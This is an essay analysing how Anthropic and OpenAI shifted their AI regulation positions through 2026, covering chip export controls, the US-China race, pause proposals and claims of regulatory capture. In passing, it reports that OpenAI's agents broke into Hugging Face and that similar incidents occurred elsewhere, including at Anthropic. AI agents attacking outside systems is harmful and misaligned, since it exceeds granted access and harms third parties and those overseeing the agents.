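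It is harder to show that the position damaged Anthropic's relations with the administration. Amodei did attack a decision Trump had made himself. But when the government put export controls on Anthropic's own models in June 2026, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" over the release of Fable 5 (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The White House's earlier complaint about fear-based regulatory capture concerned state AI laws.

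OpenAI competes with the same Chinese models as Anthropic and would also gain from export controls, but Altman publicly doubted the controls, so rivalry with China cannot explain Anthropic's position by itself. However, OpenAI's plans in the Gulf gave it interests that Anthropic did not share.

### Chips in late 2026

Amodei still wants controls on chip sales to China. In his September essay on pacing AI development, he called for America to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment while also seeking China's cooperation on a slowdown (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). In July, he denied lobbying for a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download (Chen, *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities*, 2026). OpenAI's main policy proposals of 2026 dealt with testing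 and audits rather than chip controls.

American policy has moved towards Anthropic's position. On 16 November the Commerce Department published a rule requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that they would be diverted to China. American companies that run data centres in those countries are exempt. Overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or may face export restrictions, AsiaOne reports. Chhabra had asked the Senate a year earlier to close this kind of loophole. The new rule also formally rescinded the diffusion rule, which the department had stopped enforcing in 2025.

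Anthropic's arguments may have had little to do with the timing. Days earlier, Huang had resigned from Nvidia after reports of an affair with a woman who had worked at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny over possible chip smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, said the revelations had undermined the case for selling chips to China, because Huang and Nvidia had been its main advocates. The new rule, however, targets smuggling and overseas data centres, not the direct H200 sales that Amodei had condemned in Davos.

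## Can a company warn against an AI race and still want to lead China?

OpenAI and Anthropic both warned early on about AI developers racing each other, and both later urged America to stay ahead of China. Amodei argues that these aims are compatible, because a country with a secure lead has time to be careful. His argument works only if the leading country slows down, and until late 2026 there was little sign that it would.

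### What the founders said before 2024

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if another safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI did not limit the promise to American projects or to democracies.

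Altman was still talking about cooperation in 2023. That May, he and two OpenAI colleagues suggested that leading developers could agree, with the backing of an international body, to limit how much frontier AI improved each year. In June, he spoke by video to a conference in Beijing, where he said China had some of the best AI talent in the world and asked Chinese researchers to help make advanced AI safe.

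"Core Views on AI Safety", which Anthropic published in March 2023, warned that rapid progress could set off races in which companies or countries deploy AI systems they cannot trust. Anthropic had itself held back the first version of Claude, which it trained in spring 2022. It kept the model for safety research and began deploying it only when publicly available systems had nearly caught up.

Amodei's best-known early safety paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), is about accidents rather than rivalry between countries. But in July 2023, four months after "Core Views", he told the Senate that keeping AI from adversaries would give America the "breathing room" to regulate its own companies strictly. Anthropic's wish to stay ahead of rival countries is therefore almost as old as its warning about races.

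### An alliance of democracies

In July 2024 Altman wrote in the Washington Post that the future of AI would be either democratic, led by America and its allies, or authoritarian, and that there was no third option. He asked for better security at AI companies, more data centres and power plants, and clear rules on exports. He still supported cooperation, including new international institutions and continued talks with China, but he now wanted America to cooperate from a position of strength.

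Amodei went further that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good AI could do. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear, if temporary, advantage in powerful AI. It would secure its supply chain, build quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it, until its rivals were better off joining than competing. In *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, Corr (2025) welcomed the idea as a peaceful route to reform, partly because AI could help Chinese citizens get past censorship.

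In that essay, Amodei wanted the lead mainly to protect democracy, and his plan included building quickly. Anthropic soon began to describe AI development as a race too. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) told a House committee that America could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning was necessary and not enough, because safety mattered as well.

### Amodei's answer to ChinaTalk

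In February 2025 Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk, reminded Amodei that he and others in AI safety had warned for years about racing, and asked how he had come to support export controls.

Amodei said he was still worried about a race. If America and China were equally advanced, he argued, both would keep developing AI because it has so much economic and military value. Opponents of AI safety laws said that China would overtake America if America slowed down, and he called that argument "absolutely correct". But if America were two years ahead, he said, it could spend perhaps six months of that lead making its own systems safe and still be in front.

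He said the two ways to stay ahead are to speed up and to hold the rival back. Speeding up leaves less time for caution, while export controls widen the lead without reducing that time. He admitted the plan might be futile.

Amodei told Schneider that he had long held this view but was talking about it for the first time. But he had given the Senate a short version nineteen months earlier.

The argument consists of four claims: evenly matched rivals cannot be cautious without falling behind, a lead provides time, export controls can secure the lead, and the leader will use that time for safety.

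### Can evenly matched rivals afford caution?

A simple calculation shows when rushing makes sense. Suppose two countries are level and one is already rushing. The other will lose if it is careful, but has an even chance of winning if it rushes too. If winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, rushing is worth 0.5 before counting the added danger. Suppose also that a disaster would hurt both countries and be ten times as bad as winning is good. The second country should then rush only if doing so adds less than 5 percentage points to the chance of disaster. If rushing adds 1 point, the expected harm is 0.1, and the country should rush. If it adds 10 points, the expected harm is 1, and the country should be careful even though its rival is not.

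Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who heads the Future of Life Institute, called the entente plan a "suicide race" in an October 2024 reply to *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argued that nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people, so everyone would lose whichever country built it first, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He wanted America and China, each acting purely out of self-interest, to stop their own companies from building AI they could not control, and then to press other countries to do the same.

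Amodei disagrees about the strength of the evidence. He told ChinaTalk that the arguments for catastrophe worried him but were nowhere near strong enough to make two competing superpowers stop, and that people who wanted a pause should make finding better evidence their "number one task." In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he complained that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 had called for extreme action without evidence to justify it.

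He also told ChinaTalk that the world would learn a lot about the danger over the next 12 to 18 months. Seventeen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which helped convince him that companies should slow down. But the attack did little damage, and he did not treat it as the proof that would make a pause possible. However, if Tegmark is right about the odds, America has no reason to hurry even if China does.

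### How much time would a lead buy?

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that any slowdown by American companies should be "limited by the lead" they held over authoritarian countries, chiefly China (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If they slowed down more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

The American lead was probably much shorter than the two years he had imagined on ChinaTalk. In 2026, the Asia Society estimated it at two to three months. The true lead may be longer, because such estimates usually compare public models and American companies have stronger ones they have not released. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, published that May, described a substantial American lead in computing power but said Chinese laboratories were "not far behind" in model intelligence.

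In the September essay, Amodei argued that extra time had become more useful. He wrote that studying the alignment of 2023's models would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria, whereas current models can teach researchers a lot about what can go wrong. He thought that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, but a lead of two or three months is too short to allow that delay.

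Amodei's proposals for waiting periods raise the same problem. Häggström thought the 84 days of voluntary waiting across six generations of Claude were far too little, but they would use up nearly all of a three-month lead. The legal wait Amodei wants, 60 to 90 days per generation, would add 12 to 18 months over the same six generations. That is about as long as he says safety needs, but at least four times the lead. The real delay would be shorter because developers could keep working with their older models while they waited.

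Amodei's rule also assumes that China would not slow down if America did. But Anthropic says Chinese developers stay close partly by distilling American models. If so, slower American progress would leave them with less to copy, and America could slow down by more than its present lead without falling behind. Amodei's evidence for stricter controls on distillation is therefore also evidence that his limit on slowing down is too low.

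### Would export controls secure the lead?

Chhabra told the Senate in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor America could control in its gap with China. The record since then is mixed, partly because America never applied all the controls Anthropic wanted.

Schneider asked Amodei about Nvidia's objection that export controls create customers for Huawei. Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but said this hardly mattered because he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. He wanted policy to focus on those years. His case for controls therefore depends on his forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon. If it takes until 2040, the controls may only have given China a reason to build its own chip industry.

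Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that one country can have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and engineers, and that AI-controlled drones still need minerals, energy and supply chains. He thinks a lead matters only if it gives one side an ability that the other cannot counter, such as a cyberattack it has no defence against. This is a fair criticism of Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would let China dominate democracies militarily. It also weakens the reason for limiting a slowdown so tightly, because America could fall slightly behind on model benchmarks without losing a war.

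### How the plan looks from China

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a Current Affairs response to *The Adolescence of Technology*, accuses Amodei of ignoring what political scientists call the security dilemma. A country that arms itself for defence can frighten its neighbours into arming too, which leaves everyone less safe. The article points out that "entente" was also the name of one of the alliances that fought the First World War, when a local conflict drew in two armed blocs.

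The magazine also argues that Amodei confuses autocracy with aggression. Autocracy describes how a state treats its own people, and a repressive state does not necessarily threaten others. It argues that America has behaved more aggressively abroad than China this century, so an American lead would not make the world safer. The distinction is a good one, but a country's past conduct is a weak guide to what it would do with an overwhelming military advantage that no country has yet had. That uncertainty applies to both America and China, but Amodei says much more about what China might do.

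Bauschard also warns that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were about to gain a lasting advantage, they might act against Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects before that happened. Beijing could see a large American lead as "a closing window", even though the lead might give Americans more time.

The Chinese response to the September essay gives the objection some support. The commerce ministry called the essay proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted the need to work with China while openly trying to widen the American lead. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering.

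Official statements like these reveal little about what Chinese developers would do if America relaxed. A blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, is more informative. He expected AI to outdo him at his own speciality within a year, but saw no point in holding back, because other companies would build the same systems anyway. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race," he wrote, as translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu is one engineer, and he was describing competition between companies more than between states, but his reason for continuing is the same as Amodei's.

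The main reply to the security dilemma argument is that China would race no matter what America did. China made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, seven years before America's broad export controls. Amodei told ChinaTalk that, as he understood it, American officials who had gone to discuss AI safety with China had found little interest. He thought agreements might still make things "10% safer" and that America should make them for that gain.

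By late 2026 the United States and China were cooperating a little despite the export controls. In his November essay, Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Unlike a slowdown, however, a hotline doesn't require either country to give anything up.

Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, governance must include countries outside any one alliance. It proposes a United Nations process to work out how countries could verify each other's promises, drawing on experience with arms control. Amodei's September plan does include coordination with authoritarian governments, but only as its final step, and the first two steps require nothing of China.

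### Would the leader slow down?

Companies lead the American side of the race, and they compete with each other. A two-year lead over China would not help Anthropic if it feared losing its customers to OpenAI in two months.

Amodei answered this question in 2025 by telling ChinaTalk that Western companies can all be brought under the same law, whereas no government has authority over both America and China. His argument relied on laws that could make companies slow down, but the laws Anthropic asked for that year required only transparency, which a company could provide without ever slowing down.

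He also counted on companies copying each other's good practices, which he calls a "race to the top". In the November essay he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The method works best for the leading company, and he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude in 2022 shows that a developer can choose to wait, but also that waiting may achieve little, since OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and set off the race anyway.

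The leader may also be tempted to use its time to get further ahead. In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Amodei suggested that America and its allies might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI. By September 2026, he wanted companies to slow that process down. A country cannot use the same months both to extend its lead as fast as possible and to make its systems safe, and between the two essays Amodei changed his mind about which mattered more.

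The argument depends on trusting American companies, and Shultz doubts they deserve it. Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies were "carefully preventing". But an American company's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Amodei himself wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Because America leads, its companies have so far run into the new dangers first.

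### Amodei's position on a pause

According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, Amodei still thought in January 2026 that slowing AI down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. By September he was asking the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk backed him within hours. Altman's support moved him back towards OpenAI's May 2023 proposal to limit how fast frontier AI improves.

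Within days, Trump called the idea of a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Trump was using the argument that slowing down would let China win, which Amodei had called absolutely correct in 2025. Companies that present AI as a contest with China should expect politicians to cite that contest when opposing safety measures too.

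On 30 November Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believed developers could make it safe. Six days later he wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that he would support a truly global pause if countries could verify it. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, stresses that the pause would have to include China. Amodei thought such a pause was very unlikely, and even less likely to last, but worth attempting. He considered a worldwide slowdown more realistic.

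A verified global pause would remove his worry about authoritarian states, but it would still delay AI's benefits. His December post therefore suggests that he now considers a pause worth the delay, and that his main objection is China. A pause would be hard to verify because inspectors would need to know what large computing centres were doing without learning their secrets. America would also give up its chance to extend its lead.

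Without such an agreement, Amodei still plans, as he told ChinaTalk, to hold China back with export controls and use some of the lead to develop AI more slowly at home. But Anthropic has now begun to slow its own development. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had postponed its next training run. The delay is at least six weeks, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*, and Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from core development to safety, alignment and monitoring.

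Six weeks is about a quarter of the six months Amodei had talked of spending, and at least half of a lead of two to three months. It is the best evidence so far that a leading developer will use some of its time for safety. But Anthropic was using up its own lead over OpenAI and Google, while Amodei's claim was about America's lead over China, which shrinks only if the other American companies slow down too. He now wants a law requiring them all to slow down, but the president seems unlikely to sign one.

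His rule also limits how much a company can slow down but doesn't require it to slow down at all. A company could follow the rule by estimating that America's lead was small and not slowing down.

In November, Amodei said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In December, he said that Anthropic should not pause alone. If Anthropic lost confidence in safety while Chinese companies kept building, it could not follow both statements.

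## Do commercial interests explain the changes?

Commercial interests explain OpenAI's retreat from licensing fairly well, but they explain only part of what Anthropic did. Anthropic asked for weaker rules in 2024 and 2025 while its revenue was growing rapidly, which fits a commercial motive. In 2026, when it had far more to lose, it asked for much stricter rules. Critics led by the White House adviser David Sacks instead accuse Anthropic of wanting too much regulation because it would hurt its rivals.

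### One statement, three explanations

Suppose a chief executive who once asked for mandatory safety tests now tells legislators that it is too early to write tests into law. If his company has been captured by commercial interests, he says this because tests would delay its products. If he is adapting his strategy, he still wants the tests but thinks the legislature will pass only something milder. If he has sincerely changed his mind, he has seen tests go out of date and fears that a law would keep bad ones in place. He would say the same thing in each case, and he may not know himself which reason mattered most.

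His other behaviour is more revealing. A captured company should ask for less as it has more revenue to protect, and should support strict rules only when somebody else bears the burden. A strategist's requests should follow elections and vetoes, and should grow again once politicians are more receptive. A leader who has changed his mind should be able to name the evidence, and should keep the new view when it becomes inconvenient. Five questions help to separate these cases:

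1. Did the change follow new money or new evidence?
2. Did it favour the company? A policy can be both right and profitable, so a yes proves little, but a no counts strongly against commercial capture.
3. Did it cost the company anything, such as sales, contracts or allies?
4. Had its leaders said beforehand what would change their position? Anyone can invent a reason afterwards, but not one they published two years earlier.
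5. Did the company ask for the same things in private as in public?

### What a month of delay would cost

The argument that commercial interests explain the changes starts with how fast Anthropic's revenue grew. Its annualised revenue, meaning what it would earn in a year at its current rate, was about $100 million at the end of 2023. By April 2025 it was $2 billion, double the figure four months earlier, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. That October, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) put it at $7 billion, up from $1 billion nine months earlier.

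If a licensing system had delayed all of that growth by one month, Anthropic would have lost roughly a twelfth of the $6 billion increase, or $500 million, over the nine months. The same delay in 2023, when annualised revenue rose from almost nothing to $100 million, would have cost about $8 million. Both figures are probably too high, because a company can keep selling its older models while it waits. Even so, the same rule would have cost Anthropic far more in 2025 than in 2023.

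Investors had also put $14 billion into Anthropic by the spring of 2025. "You can't really fight the market head-on," Amodei told Bloomberg Businessweek. In early 2026 he said on a podcast that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", Rogelberg reported.

| When | What Anthropic asked for | Its finances at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Tests that a model must pass before release | Annualised revenue under $100 million |
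| July 2024 | Little enforcement before harm | Annualised revenue under $1 billion |
| September 2025 | A transparency law, SB 53 | Annualised revenue between $2 billion and $7 billion |
| June 2026 | Outside tests and a government power to block releases | Valuation of $380 billion in February |
| November 2026 | Waiting periods and a power to block training | Stock market listing, at about $1.75 trillion |

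The first three rows fit commercial capture, but less well than they seem to, because Anthropic's largest retreat came between July 2023 and July 2024, before most of the revenue arrived. It was already spending Amazon's money by then, though, and may have been protecting sales it expected. The last two rows show the opposite of what we would expect from commercial capture. The Associated Press reported the $1.75 trillion valuation after Anthropic's first day of trading, eleven days before Amodei proposed giving the government the power to stop companies from training models.

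The timing of OpenAI's changes fits a commercial explanation better. Investors valued the company at just under $30 billion when Altman proposed a licensing agency in May 2023. On 31 March 2025 it announced a funding round of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, and less than six weeks later Altman told the Senate that prior approval would be disastrous. He offered almost no new evidence for the change. OpenAI has since accepted compulsory audits and federal testing, which cost money, but it still opposes a power to block releases, the rule that could cost it the most in delayed sales. Its June 2026 plan protected its release dates if the testing agency fell behind.

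Anthropic's requests on SB 1047 also mostly favoured Anthropic. It asked that the bill create no new regulator, impose fewer fines before harm occurred, allow more time to report incidents and protect whistleblowers more narrowly. Its liability proposal was the exception, since Anthropic would have been among the first defendants. SB 53 then dropped the liability and kept penalties that were small for a large developer, with a maximum fine of $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every 75 minutes at its October 2025 revenue.

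### Money from the Gulf

In July 2025 Amodei told staff in an internal Slack message that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reported on 24 July that the message had leaked. Amodei accepted that the plan would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

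Anthropic had previously turned down Saudi money, but it now needed capital to stay competitive. "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are," Amodei wrote, according to The American Bazaar. He thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* treated the message as a sign that even companies that had promoted themselves as ethical were abandoning their ethics to pay for data centres. The Decoder contrasted it with Amodei's earlier argument that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's next funding round that September.

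Amodei was writing for his own employees, so the message is unusually good evidence of how he reasons when a principle conflicts with the company's need for capital. He named the principle and said that breaking it was a real loss, but he broke it anyway. His justification followed from the argument he had given the Senate for founding Anthropic, which was that a company has to stay at the frontier to influence AI, and that staying there is expensive. The same reasoning could justify almost any compromise that brought in enough money.

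However, the message was about investors, not legislation. In September, the same month the Qatari fund invested, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies. Its decision to give up those sales is hard to explain if money decides everything at Anthropic.

### Weakened promises and governance

Critics also point out that the companies have rewritten their voluntary safety plans as competition has grown. Anthropic's plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did constrain the company at first. In February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, members of the safety team warned that the model might help people make biological weapons. Staff offered to work through the night and finish the tests within 72 hours. Amodei told them that they would do a bad job that way and should take longer, Bloomberg Businessweek reported. After almost a week the team concluded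 that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, a delay Amodei called "painful".

A year later, Time magazine reported that Anthropic had dropped the policy's central pledge not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The company argued that stopping would achieve little if its rivals carried on. OpenAI had already loosened its own plan, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, writing that it might relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

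Both companies thus gave competition as a reason for promising less, so it is more plausible that competition also affected what they asked of lawmakers. But Anthropic had also cited competitive pressure in arguing for SB 53. If competition weakens voluntary promises, a company that sincerely wants safeguards should want a law that binds everyone. Anthropic's broken pledge is therefore better evidence about the value of self-regulation than about the company's motives for supporting regulation.

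Some critics conclude that Anthropic's intentions hardly matter while its leaders answer to nobody outside the company. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, argued this in a 2025 essay, *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy*. He collected cases in which he thought Anthropic's leaders had contradicted themselves or lobbied to weaken useful rules, and urged employees to demand answers. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned in February 2026, wrote about "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" in a letter quoted by Rogelberg. The writer Matthew Yglesias told Bloomberg Businessweek that "if you're racing, it's hard to be safe", and that although he believes Amodei is acting in good faith, this may not change the structural problem.

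Anthropic's main safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no Anthropic stock and choose a majority of the board. This arrangement, which most companies lack, reduces investors' power to dictate policy. Yet the trustees cannot make the company tell lawmakers the truth or stick to a position, and they too depend on Anthropic staying in business. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks President Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want the government to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

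### What researchers have found about industry influence

Social scientists use "regulatory capture" more strictly than most people in this debate do. Wei, Ezell and colleagues define it in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. By that definition, a company that lobbies for a good law, or lobbies unsuccessfully for a bad one, has not achieved regulatory capture.

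In January and February 2024 Kevin Wei, the first author, held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in America and Europe. He did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence, meaning that companies shape which problems and solutions lawmakers consider. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence through universities in 10, and the companies' control of information about their own systems in 9.

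Most of these experts feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said developers had not yet made AI profitable, so they had no market to protect, but that reason no longer holds. The other thought compliance costs could hardly keep anyone out when a single training run might cost a billion dollars, which is still a good reply to Sacks.

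In the interviews, a think tank executive worried that voluntary plans like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were setting the agenda for regulation. The following year, SB 53 required large developers to publish such plans. A former congressional staffer, also interviewed, suggested that large companies may want to turn what they already do into law, because they then avoid new costs while forcing competitors to meet the same standard. Anthropic later said that SB 53 would formalise its existing practices.

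The interviews took place before the fight over SB 1047, with a small sample of 17 experts chosen partly for convenience. They indicate what informed people feared but don't measure what companies did. Most of the experts did not believe that industry had yet captured American AI policy.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 methods of influence and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Of these articles, 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Appeals to the national interest were also frequent. OpenAI used all three arguments in 2025, when it warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and help China.

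The counts are rough. Two people coded each article separately, and before discussing their differences they had chosen exactly the same methods for only 21 of the 100 articles and had no methods in common for 35. Many instances also concern companies ignoring copyright or privacy law, which is different from influencing AI legislation. Birhane and colleagues write that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

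Other scholars worry more about strict rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from AI may give dominant companies influence, because they have to ask those companies how the technology works. California's legislature did rely on Anthropic in this way over SB 1047, though Anthropic advised it to regulate less. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly because industry might capture it, but acknowledges that large technology companies have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers to competition.

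### Sacks's accusation

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of advanced AI, which he called "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted in Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*). His proposals were mild. According to 404 Media, he wanted companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns.

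Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, replied on X the next day. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

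Most of the people who took sides had money at stake. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, whose firm Greylock had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Musk, who runs a competitor, endorsed Sacks's reply to Hoffman in one word, although he had supported SB 1047, a much stricter bill than the one Anthropic had just backed. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused safety groups of using California to "sneak in" national AI laws. Wei and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern in 2023, when companies and investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, made accusations of capture that seemed to serve their own interests.

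Amodei answered on 21 October. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts smaller companies, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption to protect startups. He added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also stressed Anthropic's areas of agreement with the administration, citing a $200 million defence agreement and his own support for building more power plants.

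The exemption is the better of the two arguments about startups because it protects Anthropic's competitors as well as its customers, at least until the competitors grow. Anthropic could want startups that build apps on Claude to thrive and still want those that train rival models to fail. Sacks's theory also implies that the other large developers should have welcomed SB 53 as a barrier against newcomers, but Nolan reported that Anthropic was the only major AI developer to back it.

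Critics have repeated the accusation in several forms. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had stopped a large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. When a senator expressed alarm at the news, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that he was being manipulated by people who wanted regulatory capture and hoped to regulate open-source models "out of existence" (Rogelberg). According to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic*, 25 companies signed a letter in favour of open-weight models in July 2026, and Anthropic's absence prompted claims, which Amodei denied, that it was quietly lobbying against such models.

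In October 2026, shortly before Anthropic went public, Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’*). Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about danger to make their products look powerful. Such talk might have impressed investors in 2023, but it seems less likely to help sell shares when the chief executive is also asking the whole industry to slow down.

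### Which accusation fits the record?

Sacks and the critics who speak of commercial capture can't both be right about the same decision. A company that puts its own sales first, as the critics claim, should resist tests, audits and fines, while one that wants to burden its rivals, as Sacks claims, should ask for rules with high fixed costs, low thresholds and no exemptions, which large developers can afford and small ones can't.

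| What Anthropic did | Fits a wish for lighter rules? | Fits a wish to burden rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Asked California to drop the new regulator and most early fines in SB 1047 (2024) | Yes | No |
| Called for tighter chip controls (2025) | No bearing, since they barely bind Anthropic | Yes, for Chinese rivals |
| Opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | No | Weakly |
| Criticised New York's RAISE bill, partly on behalf of smaller companies (2025) | Yes | No |
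| Endorsed SB 53, which largely exempts smaller companies (2025) | Partly, since it added few costs | Only for other large developers |
| Proposed outside tests and a power to block releases (June 2026) | No | Possibly, but Anthropic would face both |
| Circulated a draft bill weaker than its public proposal (autumn 2026) | Yes | No |

Sacks's accusation fits the state laws poorly, though they were his main complaint. Anthropic tried to weaken two of the three bills in the table and wanted small companies exempted from the third. The accusation fits Anthropic's positions on chips and open-weight models better. Mandatory tests before release would burden developers of open-weight models most, because they cannot recall a model after publishing it, so Anthropic could gain from such tests without asking for a ban on open-weight models. But the tests would also delay Anthropic's own models, which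 in 2026 were among the most capable and so among the most likely to fail.

Commercial interests explain the negotiations over SB 1047 and the leaked draft, which Hashim read as Anthropic putting its business interests ahead of its stated safety concerns. They do not explain the June 2026 proposal to let the government block releases. That power could cost Anthropic months of revenue growth, and no rival or legislature was forcing the company to propose it.

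One could combine the two accusations into a claim that would fit any record, including every row of the table, namely that Anthropic supports whatever helps it at the time, with lighter rules when it is vulnerable and stricter ones when it is strong. The congressional staffer's suggestion is more useful because it could be proved wrong. If Anthropic mainly wants to turn its own practices into law, it should never ask the law to require more than it already does. SB 53 fits that prediction, but the waiting period of November 2026 does not, because Anthropic proposed a much longer legal wait than the one it adopted for itself. A longer wait would put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage if every competitor had to observe it, but it would still slow the company down more than its own rule does.

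The two companies also differ on the other tests. Amodei said in August 2024 that stricter rules might make sense within two to three years, whereas Altman never said what would turn him against licensing. Anthropic gave up Chinese-owned customers and angered the White House. Its best-known loss came in March 2026, when the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk, but that resulted from a dispute over its limits on military use rather than over legislation (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI suffered little beyond criticism from former employees for moving away from licensing.

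### Private lobbying

The best evidence would be what the companies ask for in private, but there is little of it. Wei and colleagues wrote that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private, and cited as one example OpenAI's papers on the EU's AI Act, which Time obtained in 2023.

Amodei says that Anthropic is different. In his December 2026 post, translated by 凤凰网科技, he wrote that the company advocates exactly the positions it has published, in every setting. He also wrote that during the fight over SB 1047, an investor made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright. He did not name the investor, so readers cannot check the story, but Anthropic did not oppose the bill outright.

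The draft bill is the main evidence against Amodei, because it would have overridden more state law than Anthropic's public framework allowed. He calls that a mistake in execution. Mowshowitz had written in October, in reply to Cimino's earlier defence of the draft, that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it is asking for, even if it would ideally like more. An honest mistake could have made the draft either stricter or weaker than the framework, but all the known differences on preemption, evaluators and court orders favoured developers.

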